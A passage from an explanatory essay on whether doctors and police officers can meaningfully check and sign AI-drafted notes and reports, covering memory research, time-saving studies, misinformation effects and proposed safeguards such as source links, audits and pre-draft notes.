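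The template suits some tools better than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* distinguishes between products that have officers type in the facts, those that interview the officer, and those that work from body-camera recordings. An officer who typed in the facts could sign the Maricopa statement with confidence. When the draft is made from audio, the software also selects which facts to include, which is hard to describe as help with grammar and organisation.

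### When the officer no longer writes the account

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, set out the legal objections in a 2025 law review article. Resch, in *Generative Suspicion*, summarises them for defence lawyers. Ferguson starts with the police report, which is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to choose charges, judges use it to decide whether to detain someone, and both sides use it to negotiate a guilty plea. In minor cases the only competing account may be the defendant's. If the defendant pleads guilty, nobody cross-examines the officer, who therefore never has to keep the promise to testify made in Axon's acknowledgement.

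Ferguson also objects that much of the process is hidden. Instructions in the software steer it towards certain words, so the report may omit the language people actually used. The officer's acknowledgement need not appear in the final version. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, admitted that they had "no way to search for" reports officers had written with AI. When a case does reach trial, Ferguson would have the defence ask the officer which source they consulted when reviewing the draft, how long they spent comparing it with the recording, and what discrepancies they found. Good answers would show that premise 2 was false in that case.

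He also argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. Stanley repeats this point for the ACLU. Draft One leaves some of that writing to officers, because its bracketed gaps can require them to supply a legal justification. But Ferguson, in remarks that Futurism reprinted, fears that the ease of the technology will make officers "less careful" with their writing. If he is right, the tool weakens the habit of care that the deterrence reply depends on.

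Stanley groups the ACLU's objections under unreliable and biased AI, damage to evidence and memory, lack of transparency, and the loss of the discipline that writing imposes. The evidence argument adds most to the case against the signature. An officer's memory and a body-camera recording are two sources, and each can be used to correct the other. If the report is a summary of the recording, the court has only one independent source. The draft may also change what the officer remembers, or include something in the background that the officer never heard, which could then be used to justify a search after the fact.

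Suppose, for illustration, that the recording and the officer's memory each get a certain kind of detail wrong one time in ten, and that their errors are independent. Both will be wrong about the same detail only one time in a hundred. When only one is wrong, they will usually disagree, which alerts the court to a problem. If the officer simply accepts what the draft takes from the recording, the detail will be wrong one time in ten, with no disagreement to alert the court.

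But an officer writing unaided also relies on memory, so Premise 3 applies at least as strongly to that officer. Stanley himself calls human memory "extremely malleable". An officer who writes a report at the end of a shift may forget a remark that the camera recorded clearly. A draft based on the audio could easily be a more accurate account of what people said, and neither Ferguson nor Stanley shows that it is worse.

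The reply succeeds against the claim that AI drafting must make reports less accurate, but signing an AI draft still means something different from signing an unaided report. A sentence in an unaided report is there because the officer remembered something, or at least believed it, whereas one in a signed draft may be there because the software produced it and the officer saw no reason to object. So a department could adopt Draft One and get more accurate reports, but the court would learn less from the signatures on them. How much that matters depends on the dispute. The recording is usually the better evidence of a suspect's exact words, while only the officer can give evidence of what the officer noticed or feared.

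Stanley proposes a way to keep the two apart. The officer would first record a spoken account, which software would transcribe and tidy, and the department would preserve the audio. Draft One already lets departments allow reports based on narration alone, but Axon does not store what the officer says or types at that stage. A court could see from the audit trail that the officer had added something, but would have no record of what it was.

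## The view that checking should not depend on memory

A third view, which draws on both sides, is that someone should answer for the record, usually the person who took part in the conversation, but that this person's memory should not be the main check on the draft. Dr Amin would still sign, but the evidence about the penicillin allergy would come from a source other than memory. Four proposals follow from this view, though most of their supporters argue for only one or two.

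- Show the signer the source, with the recording or transcript beside the draft and a link from each statement to the passage behind it.
- Check by machine, using software that compares the draft with the transcript and flags anything missing or unsupported.
- Audit a sample, so that someone checks a random selection of signed records fully against the source.
- Let the other party to the conversation read the record and correct it.

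### Who proposes what

Police forces are well placed to show signers the source because they usually keep it. A lawyer for Arizona's state police told the court that the force expects troopers to check AI drafts against body-camera footage. In England, Hertfordshire police piloted ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA also lists risks and displays some of the evidence for them. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, note that many other AI tools do not show their working like this.

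O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flags for likely omissions and unsupported content among the features that scribes may gain. Researchers have begun developing similar checks for AI-drafted replies to patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 exchanges from Stanford Health Care for automatic error labelling, each with the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply.

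A Federation of American Scientists memo by a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University argues for audits in policing and asks the US Department of Justice to fund research on quality control. One option is to compare AI-assisted reports with the video every month, as police in Boulder tried. Another is to plant realistic AI errors and see whether officers correct them, which is a harder test than the mentions of squirrels that Axon plants. In dentistry, O'Kane and colleagues recommend auditing notes both before and after editing, which would separate the software's errors from those the reviewer missed.

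Taking a witness statement already includes letting the witness correct it. In Hertfordshire, the officer and the witness must agree on the text before the witness signs it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird illustrate why this helps with an AI draft in which a man took the phone from a woman's hand and cut off her emergency call. In the officer's version of the same interview, he knocked the phone out of her hand. The woman knows which version is right, but the officer may not remember, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird point out that catching an invented detail depends partly on the interviewer's memory.

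In Dr Amin's note, a source link would show that "on examination" rests on Mrs Cole's own description of her heel. It would not reveal the missing allergy, because the draft has no line about it to link from. Software could flag the allergy if it identified the remark about it as important, and Mrs Cole might notice the gap if she read the note. An auditor would probably come too late to help her, but if the practice stopped deleting recordings at sign-off, the auditor could tell it how often its scribe leaves out allergies.

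### The cost of checking everything

The most thorough remedy would be to compare every draft with its full source. Few people propose this, and a simple calculation explains why. Suppose a doctor holds twenty 15-minute visits in a day. Replaying the recordings would take

20 × 15 minutes = 300 minutes, or five hours

which is as long as the visits themselves. Reading is quicker. At 150 spoken words a minute, each visit produces a transcript of about 2,250 words. A doctor who reads 250 words a minute needs nine minutes for each transcript:

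20 × 2,250 / 250 = 180 minutes, or three hours

Both figures are low, because they leave no time to pause, go back or compare the source with the note.

Partial checks take far less time. Replaying one visit in twenty, chosen at random, takes 15 minutes. Checking three statements in each note against their source passages, at 20 seconds per statement, would take the doctor 20 minutes for the day's notes. Checks this light may not find enough errors, but a clinic could fit them into a working day.

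### How much time scribes save

Clinics buy AI scribes largely to save time, so the time saved is a rough limit on how much extra checking they can add. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. They measured how clinicians' time changed after adoption and subtracted the change among clinicians without a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic health record, a fall of 3%. Documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, or 10%. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

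Documentation time fell by more than total time in the record, so clinicians probably spent some of the saving on other work there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this may include reviewing documentation for accuracy, but they did not measure it. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis could not adjust for. Many adopters used the scribe sparingly. About a third used it for at least half their visits, and they saved 21.3 minutes.

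Randomised trials avoid the problem of self-selection, and their results are similarly mixed. Lukac and colleagues (2025) compared two commercial scribes with usual care. Rotenstein and colleagues report that one cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference. They also describe a trial at another site in which a scribe reduced total time in the record but did not reduce work outside hours once the researchers excluded outliers.

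Some smaller studies found larger savings. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, compared scribe users with a control group and found that the scribe saved 2.4 minutes in the health record per appointment. Pelletier, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, found that 84 paediatric clinicians spent 2.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment after adopting a scribe. The table applies these results to the day of twenty visits, where each transcript takes nine minutes to read.

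| Study | Measured saving | Saving over twenty visits | Transcripts the doctor could read in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, all adopters | 13.4 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 8.4 minutes | 0.9 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, primary care | 25.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 15.6 minutes | 1.7 |
| Pearlman and colleagues | 2.4 minutes per appointment | 48 minutes | 5.3 |
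| Pelletier and colleagues | 2.8 minutes per appointment | 56 minutes | 6.2 |

The last two rows probably overstate the time saved. The paediatric clinicians averaged only about six appointments a working day, so the time they saved per appointment may not carry over to a 15-minute visit. Even the largest figure would leave enough time to read less than a third of the day's transcripts. O'Kane and colleagues add that savings were more consistent in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product, and that activity logs may overstate the benefit.

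In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine Ontario doctors as each saw four simulated patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Average documentation time fell from 329 seconds to 100 with the scribe, but that measure covered typing, handwriting and pasting, not reading the draft. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .06). The total length of the encounter did not change significantly.

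When the doctors used the scribe, they did all their typing after the conversation had ended, whereas without it they did more than half while the patient was still in the room. A doctor who is unsure of a dose while typing during the visit can ask, but one who later reads a wrong dose in a draft has to remember the right one or look it up.

In other simulations that O´Kane and colleagues reviewed, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. At that rate, editing twenty notes would take an hour and a half, not including any time spent reading transcripts.

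### Police reports took as long or longer

Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer who said that users spent 82% less time writing reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, in *No Man's Hand*, the randomised trial that Stanley cited. They timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the form until the officer submitted it, so the times included checking the draft.

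The main analysis estimated a saving of about 30 minutes, but a few reports stayed open for a very long time, which pushed the standard error to 40 minutes. That result alone could not rule out a large saving. The estimate for reports finished within four hours is more informative. Officers with Draft One took about two minutes longer on these reports, with a standard error of four minutes, so an average saving of more than about six minutes is unlikely. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

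Adams and colleagues offer two explanations: officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work was entering details of every person and piece of property rather than writing the narrative. In Anchorage, the deputy police chief said that time spent reviewing drafts cut into the time saved by generating them, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Manchester dropped Draft One in 2024 too, Techdirt reports.

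Results were worse in the Hertfordshire pilot, where the average incident took 18.5 minutes longer with ADA, even though it produced a first draft in two or three minutes. This added between 43 and 67 minutes to an officer's shift. For incidents that led to an investigation, the call took six minutes longer and the administration took 48 minutes longer. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird attribute part of the extra time to checking for errors. They also heard that other officers had begun rechecking the statements later, which was not part of the official process. Disclosure adds further work, because the defence may be entitled to see each version of the transcript and statement.

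In these results, the first version of ADA sped up drafting but did not make the whole job faster. The police supplied the timings themselves, and a completely revised version was ready for its first trials when the evaluation came out. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought the longer calls might reflect greater care in gathering information.

### Editing when the source is on the screen

Editing can be slow even when memory plays no part. A clinician answering a patient's written message can see the entire message while checking an AI-drafted reply. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the work involved using messages from a large American hospital. They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written, and used a language model to match the content sentence by sentence. Two quantities describe the result:

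precision = share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply

recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains

Three small models drafted replies to 300 real messages. Measured against replies from paid clinicians who were free of the usual time pressure, the drafts averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26. A clinician turning such a draft into their own reply would have to delete 93% of it because of the low precision, and write about three quarters of the reply from scratch because of the low recall. Adapting the models improved their performance by 33%, but from a low base.

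This probably overstates the editing in practice, since a clinician may send a good reply that differs from the one they would have written. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. In it, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if doctors edit less than 30% of it, and that rewriting 75% may take more effort than starting afresh.

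One of Dartmouth's examples also shows a limit of checking against the source. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in her message would have revealed that the draft had missed this possibility, and it took a clinician to notice. Under the third view, the signer therefore still needs professional judgement, even if software does much of the comparing.

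### Small savings and a divided duty

Some clinicians would object to spending the saved minutes on checking, because even a small saving can matter a great deal to them. Rotenstein told TechTarget, a technology news site, that the documentation time saved in primary care was "actually a big deal". One doctor in Duggan, Gervase and colleagues' *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (2025) valued talking to patients without attending to a computer screen. In the largest multi-site survey that O'Kane and colleagues found, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%.

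The trial of two scribes suggests that this relief does not depend entirely on saving time. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, reports that both products improved clinicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire by similar amounts. Only one of them had measurably cut documentation time. A clinic might therefore use a few of the saved minutes for checks and keep much of the benefit, though reading three hours of transcripts a day would surely eliminate it.

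Employers may also fill the time reviewers need for checking with other work. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor and former chair of the American College of Physicians' board of regents, warns in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that expectations of efficiency may bring more work and leave less protected time for review. She wants ongoing monitoring of note quality and wants vendors to share accountability with clinicians.

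Sharing the work of checking could make doctors less careful. A doctor who knows that software has compared the note with the transcript may read it less closely, and a doctor who expects the patient to correct mistakes may leave them to the patient. Automation complacency could then extend from the summary to the check on it, and the record could lose what only a participant in the visit would know. Audits might have the opposite effect if signers knew that someone could check any of their records and would tell them what they had missed. With software and patient checks, the risk depends largely on whether a hospital tells doctors exactly what they must still check, such as examination findings and the reasons for a treatment, which a transcript often cannot confirm.

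## How much the signer remembers, and whether the draft changes the memory

Psychologists have tested something close to the critics' third premise, that signers don't remember many of the details in a draft. They record a conversation, later ask the speakers to recall everything they can, and compare the answers with the recording. Much of this research uses casual talk between volunteers, so it is only a rough guide to how much a doctor or police officer remembers.

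### How researchers score recall

Researchers divide the transcript into "idea units", the smallest pieces of speech that carry information or feeling. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who mentions that people on the same dormitory floor went to a pre-season hockey game a couple of weeks earlier. The remark counts as three units: who went, what they saw and when. People get credit for a unit if they later write down its meaning, even in different words. In the same exchange, a student who had said "Oh damn" got credit for writing "Oh that's dope".

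The scoring produces two measures:

completeness = units of the conversation that the person recalled / all units in the conversation

accuracy = units in the person's account that match the conversation / all units in the account

Suppose a conversation contains 220 units, and someone correctly recalls 50 of them and adds three that nobody said. Their completeness is 50/220, or 23%, and their accuracy is 50/53, or 94%.

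Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found much the same pattern in 60 young adults, tested in groups of three. Two people talked for five minutes about a topic such as music while the third sat just as close and played computer chess. The three rotated until every pair had talked. They then watched a 20-minute film and took a surprise test, with ten minutes to write down what they remembered of each conversation. People recalled 29.8% of what they had said themselves, 22.9% of what their partner had said to them, and 12.0% of what they could have overheard while playing chess. But about 95% of what they reported matched the recording, excluding comments and inferences.

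The chess players' result is relevant to police work because officers often hear colleagues and bystanders while attending to something else. Sergeant Gilmore, who didn't remember another officer mentioning the colour of a car, was in roughly that position.

People's accounts from memory can be highly accurate but incomplete because they choose what to report and tend to leave out whatever they are unsure of. A signer who approves a draft also approves statements they would never have volunteered. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably someone can judge a text that software wrote.

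Free recall is not always that accurate, either. In an experiment by Ross and Sicoly (1979), only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner three or four days after a conversation were correct. The most common errors were inferences that nobody had voiced and facts that the person had read before the conversation. Doctors routinely read a patient's record before a visit, so they could similarly remember an old dose from the record as one that the patient confirmed.

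### Minutes, days and weeks

In *Conversational Memory*, Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) tested people right after a conversation and again a month later. Recall fell from about 10% to 4%. After a month, people were also less accurate and reported more inferences.

In the 2023 study *MEMCONS*, Brown-Schmidt and colleagues asked 21 pairs of people to hold a conversation and then had one member of each pair write a memo of what the two had said. Somers, in *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*, reports that the memos contained 24% of the idea units and were 91% accurate. A week later, the memo writers recalled 18% of the conversation aloud and their partners recalled 13%.

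| Study | Who recalled | Delay | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Either speaker | None | About 10% |
| Stafford and colleagues | Either speaker | One month | 4% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | Speaker, own remarks | At least 20 minutes | 29.8% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | Listener, partner's remarks | At least 20 minutes | 22.9% |
| *MEMCONS* | Person who wrote a memo | One week | 18% |
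| *MEMCONS* | Partner who wrote nothing | One week | 13% |

Comparisons down the last column can mislead. People can't remember more after 20 minutes than they do immediately, so the gap between 10% and 29.8% must come from differences in the conversations, the instructions or the scoring. Stafford and colleagues found that how people reported their memories affected how much they reported. Comparisons within a study are safer, and they support the advice to sign promptly. Forgetting is usually fastest at the start, so a doctor who checks a draft at the end of the day has probably forgotten more since the morning than they will forget overnight.

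Only 4.7% of the idea units in the memo-writing study were recalled by both partners after a week. A doctor and patient who dispute a signed note may therefore find few details that both can confirm from memory. But two people together remember more than either does alone. In the 2024 experiment, the average speaker or listener recalled about 26% of the units, while 41% were recalled by at least one of the two and 12% by both. This gives some support for letting patients read their notes, because the patient may remember a remark that the doctor has forgotten.

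In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients listened to a doctor explain what to do after leaving hospital. Right afterwards, they recalled 27.8% of what the doctor had said.

### Judging a statement and noticing a gap

Checking what a draft contains is mostly recognition, which is easier than free recall because each statement acts as a cue. Reading "Her sister had breast cancer" may remind the doctor of a part of the conversation that they could not have recalled unaided. Cued recall falls between the two, because a question such as "What did she say about her family?" gives the topic but not the answer. Researchers who study patients' memory use all three methods, and *Measuring recall of medical information in non‐English‐speaking people with cancer* describes how multiple-choice questions measure recognition while more open ones measure cued recall.

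People can recognise fine detail in what someone said, although they usually recall exact wording poorly. Hjelmquist (1984), in *Memory for Conversations*, found that they could tell exact transcriptions from paraphrases. A signer who recalls 23% of a conversation may therefore be able to judge more than that, because much of the rest may come back when the draft mentions it.

Recognition can also fail because a false statement feels familiar. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. About a week later, they saw 40 of these sentences mixed with 20 new ones and had to identify those they had worked on. Participants recognised 86.9% of their own sentences. They correctly rejected 81.8% of the new sentences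 when the problem was also new, but only 60.8% when they had worked on the problem.

Some of those sentences should have been easy to reject. One proposed "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp", genetically modified to collect microplastics. The researchers put a distinctive name like this in every new sentence about a familiar problem, and participants still accepted about four in ten of those sentences. A fabrication in a clinical note is usually less conspicuous because it concerns the patient's actual complaint and uses the doctor's usual phrases.

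A rough calculation shows the difficulty this creates for a signer without the recording. Suppose a draft contains 40 statements, two of them fabricated, and the signer recognises statements about as well as these participants did on familiar problems. The signer would on average doubt

2 × 0.608 = 1.2 fabricated statements

and also

38 × (1 − 0.869) = 5.0 true ones.

Four out of five doubts would be mistaken. A signer who deleted every doubtful line would do more harm than good, and one who noticed how often the doubts were wrong might reasonably start to ignore them. Most signers' doubts should be right more often than this, since they review a draft within a week of the conversation and can use medical knowledge as well as memory. But a signer who can't consult the source has no way to tell which doubts to act on.

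The recall figures in the table apply much more directly to omissions, which give the signer nothing to recognise. A draft can still help if it covers a related topic. For instance, a line about penicillin might remind a doctor of a reaction to another drug. But a fluent draft can also hide an omission because it looks complete.

Reading the draft may even make a missing remark harder to recall. *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation* (Coman, Manier and Hirst, 2009) found that when people talked about some parts of their memories of the 11 September attacks, the parts they left out became harder to recall. A draft that covers eight of a patient's nine concerns could have the same effect on the ninth, though Coman and colleagues studied conversation rather than the reading of summaries.

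### Which details survive

A person can remember what a conversation was about and still get the words wrong. In 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, testified to the Senate about his meetings with President Nixon. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares his testimony with tape recordings that emerged later. Dean quoted Nixon as saying that "a million dollars is no problem". On the tape, Nixon said "you could get a million dollars" and that he knew where to get it. Dean was right about the substance but put the conversation eight days too early.

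That would be good enough for many lines in a clinical note, but not for a dose, or for a police report that depends on whether a suspect reached "into" his waistband or "toward" it. These experiments score idea units by meaning, so someone can score well without remembering such details exactly.

It is less clear whether people remember their own remarks better than other people's. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found that they did in both experiments, and after a week recall was 16.7% for their own remarks and 12.7% for other people's. Stafford and colleagues found the opposite. One proposed explanation is that people don't bother to report their own trivial remarks from a casual chat. If the advantage for one's own remarks holds in more serious conversations, a doctor is better placed to correct the draft's record of an instruction they gave than of a symptom the patient described. That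 would be unfortunate, since most of a patient's history is what the patient said.

When a remark was made may also affect whether the doctor remembers it. In the 2024 experiment, people recalled more from the beginning of a conversation than from the end. Patients sometimes leave an important concern until the last minute, as Mrs Cole did with her penicillin reaction. But the participants may have written down the conversation in order and tired before reaching the end, in which case a doctor checking a draft would not have the same problem.

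Defenders of sign-off can fairly object that most of the forgotten material is not worth recording. The idea units in these experiments include greetings, jokes and remarks about hockey. People remember surprising remarks better than ordinary ones, and a new drug allergy would surprise a doctor but not a student. Doctors also know which facts will affect treatment. They can reasonably be expected to recall much more than a quarter of what matters in a visit.

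Older evidence about handwritten and typed records suggests that this selection is uneven. When researchers compared medical records with verbatim transcripts of outpatient visits, the records contained 92% of the information about the main complaint and 71% of that about the present illness, but only 29% of the other medical history. Some of the omissions were probably deliberate, so the figures don't measure forgetting. They do suggest that doctors give less attention to facts outside the reason for the visit, which often include allergies.

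### Clinicians at work

Direct tests of clinicians' memory are rare. *Therapist memory for treatment contents* (Callaway, Milner and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 therapists treating 172 people for depression. Right after certain sessions, each therapist spent ten minutes listing the insights, skills and strategies they wanted the patient to remember. Better recall, measured by the number of points listed, was associated with better outcomes on some measures, but many comparisons showed no reliable link. This count doesn't measure what proportion of the session a therapist remembered. The task also concerned what the therapist had tried to teach, whereas someone checking a clinical note mostly needs to remember what the patient reported.

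The same research group found that therapists remembered more when they were trained in techniques for helping patients remember. According to *Maximizing benefits from evidence-based psychological treatments*, the techniques that helped the therapists most were those that had them recall and repeat a point themselves. Doctors who use an AI scribe may get some of this benefit by accident, because they often say their findings aloud for the software to capture.

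Doctors also go over the material when they write a note while the patient talks, and AI scribes remove that step. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), Huang, Jelich and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used scribes, and observed some of them at work. All 17 described correcting transcription errors as a burden, and they relied on their memory of the visit to do it. Five said they remembered less when they used a scribe, and one suggested that writing notes had previously fixed the visit in memory.

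Lecture experiments give some support to the idea that people remember slightly less when they expect a device to keep the information for them. In one experiment from *Snap & Write*, students remembered 20% of the content they had photographed and 23% of the content they hadn't. Taking notes improved their memory. The effect of photography was small, though, and remembering a lecture slide is different from remembering a patient.

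A scribe could also improve the doctor's memory by letting them listen. Ten of Huang and colleagues' 17 doctors said it helped them listen actively and engage with the patient, and the chess players' poor recall suggests that divided attention impairs memory. So a doctor with a scribe may take in more of the visit but do less to reinforce the memory afterwards. Huang and colleagues asked doctors for their impressions and did not test their memory, so a scribe could improve or worsen memory overall.

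After several similar visits on the same day, a doctor may clearly remember that somebody mentioned chest pain on stairs but not be sure which patient it was. The 2024 experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people who took part in a conversation correctly identified who had said what about 96% of the time. But each of them had only two partners and three conversations, on different topics, whereas a clinic may include five patients with high blood pressure, three of whom have just changed tablets. Zindulka and colleagues' results are a better guide to this risk, since participants were about twice as likely to claim a new sentence as their own when they had worked on the same problem. Callaway and colleagues also give large caseloads as a reason to doubt therapists' recall.

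### How a draft can alter the memory used to check it

The misinformation effect occurs when false information that a person encounters after an event distorts their memory of it. In the standard experiment, people watch a film of a crime, later read or hear an account with some details changed, and then take a memory test. Some report having seen the changed details. One explanation is that people remember a detail better than they remember where they got it. A doctor who reads "500 mg" in a draft may easily recall the figure a minute later and take that ease as a sign that they said it.

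If this happens during sign-off, the signer's agreement with the draft is weaker evidence than it appears, because part of the memory that seems to confirm the draft would have come from the draft itself.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested how AI-generated police reports affect people's memory of an incident. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their impressions of what had happened. The reports with misinformation made participants' memory significantly worse and changed how they saw the incident. The effects were stronger among people who identified strongly with the police.

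The researchers also tested two safeguards. Some participants looked for errors as they read the report, and some watched body-camera footage. The journal abstract calls these measures "largely effective". The same team's conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection "partial". Both descriptions can be true if the safeguards removed much of the distortion but not all of it.

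These participants had read about the incident rather than lived through it, which limits what the experiment can show about officers. They remembered a text, and the misleading report was another text on the same subject, so the two were easy to confuse. An officer remembers a room, a voice and their own actions, which should help to separate the event from a later account of it. Officers would probably be harder to mislead about what they did or saw, but may not be about a stranger's exact words or something said in the background. Many officers presumably also identify strongly with the police, and the effect was larger among participants who did.

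The footage also gave participants their first direct view of the incident, whereas an officer who replays a recording is reviewing something familiar. Searching for errors is easier to apply in practice, since any signer can do it without the recording. But the signer must treat the draft as possibly wrong, which is hard to keep doing after dozens of good drafts.

Other research suggests that a written summary may be a fairly weak source of false memories. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read a news article. Some then read an honest or a misleading AI summary, some discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. Everyone then answered questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. People who read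 the misleading summary had slightly more than those in the control and honest groups, but that difference could have been due to chance, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested memory in the same session, while the article was still fresh. Spearing and colleagues had a larger sample and left a day between the original account and the false one, which may be why they found a clear effect from a written report. The two studies suggest that a draft is less likely to change a signer's memory if they read it soon after the conversation than if they wait until the next day.

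The chatbot result could become more relevant as products change. Huang and colleagues describe one scribe with a chat interface for producing patient summaries and referral letters. With such a tool, a doctor can go beyond reading a summary and ask, "Did she say the pain was worse at night?" If the tool gives a confident answer and shows the relevant transcript passage, the doctor can check it. Without the passage, the doctor is closer to the position of the participants who did worst.

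Reading a draft also has benefits that these experiments can obscure. Most statements in a reasonable draft are true, and reading them refreshes a fading memory. An officer who testifies months later will probably give a fuller account if they have read the report. But a court can't easily tell which parts of that account come from the officer's experience and which from the report, and the officer may not be able to either.

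### Forgetting who wrote what

Zindulka and colleagues tested this second kind of confusion directly. A week after the writing task, they asked participants whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI support, and then asked the same about the sentence that expressed it.

| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correctly remembered the idea's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
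| Participant | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| With AI | Participant | 37.7% |

People were worst at identifying where an idea came from when the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. They usually believed such ideas were their own, and would have been right more often by guessing. They also overestimated by 12% how well they had identified the origin of ideas.

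An officer who rewrites a sentence from an AI draft is similarly putting the software's content into their own words. This suggests a drawback to Axon's optional minimum for changed words, because rewording a detail might make it feel like the officer's own observation. The comparison is imperfect because Zindulka and colleagues' participants wrote whole sentences from a few keywords, while an officer may change only a few words.

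The finding also matters for disclosure, because courts and prosecutors in Arizona want to know what an AI system contributed to a report. An officer asked a week later could sincerely give a wrong answer, so a department that wants a reliable answer has to save the original draft.

### Writing a few notes before reading the draft

One response is to have signers write down the main facts before they open the draft. The ACLU of Missouri's *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency Bias* argues that police officers should record their memories before an account drawn from the body camera can contaminate them. It also warns that an officer who has first seen what the camera captured could leave out misconduct that the camera missed.

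The memo-writing study provides the best evidence that early notes preserve information. After a week, memo writers recalled 46% of the units they had put in the memo and 9% of those they had left out. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of writing, because people write down what they already remember best. The difference between memo writers and their partners is a fairer measure, and it was five percentage points.

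For sign-off, though, the written notes matter more than any improvement in memory. Suppose a doctor types "metformin up to 1,000, penicillin hives, heel by phone" as a call ends. Two hours later, the doctor can compare this short list with the draft and see that the allergy is missing, without having to recall it unaided. Reading the draft can also change the doctor's memory of the call, but it can't change the notes.

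Experienced interviewers' notes are usually accurate but incomplete. *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews With Alleged Child Abuse Victims* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared such notes with audio recordings. The notes left out 25% of the relevant details children had given, but almost never added anything false. They also left out 57% of what the investigators had said, which made it hard to tell when a child was answering a leading question. Signers' notes would probably have similar gaps, and signers will find it very hard to notice an item that is missing from both their notes and the draft.

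People can still be misled about an event after they have recalled it. In a brain-imaging experiment summarised in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, people watched a silent film of a crime and took a memory test before they heard a narrative with altered details. Some were warned, either before or after the narrative, that it might be unreliable. They made fewer errors on the final test than those who were not warned, so the early test alone had evidently not protected everyone. A signer should therefore keep the notes in view while reading the draft, and the software could add a specific warning about the errors it tends to make.

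None of these experiments tested the whole sequence of writing notes, reading a faulty draft and correcting it, so the case for notes rests on combining separate findings. That case is fairly strong for omissions, because the mechanism is simple, but weaker for small errors of wording, because a brief note is unlikely to record the exact wording.

The main drawback is time. Thirty seconds of notes after each of twenty visits takes ten minutes. That is more than the 8.4 minutes that the average adopter in Rotenstein and colleagues' study would save over such a day, but well below the savings that Pearlman and colleagues measured. Doctors who adopted a scribe to avoid typing may also resent having to type again. Hospitals would also have to keep or delete the notes, and lawyers may ask to see them in a dispute.

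A clinic could reduce the work by asking doctors to record only facts that are both important and easy to lose, such as changes to medication, new allergies, and anything the doctor saw or felt but did not say aloud. Doctors could jot these down during the visit or dictate them at the end, while the patient is still there to correct them. The scribe would also hear a dictated summary, which would make the draft more likely to be right, but the doctor would still need a separate copy to check the draft against.

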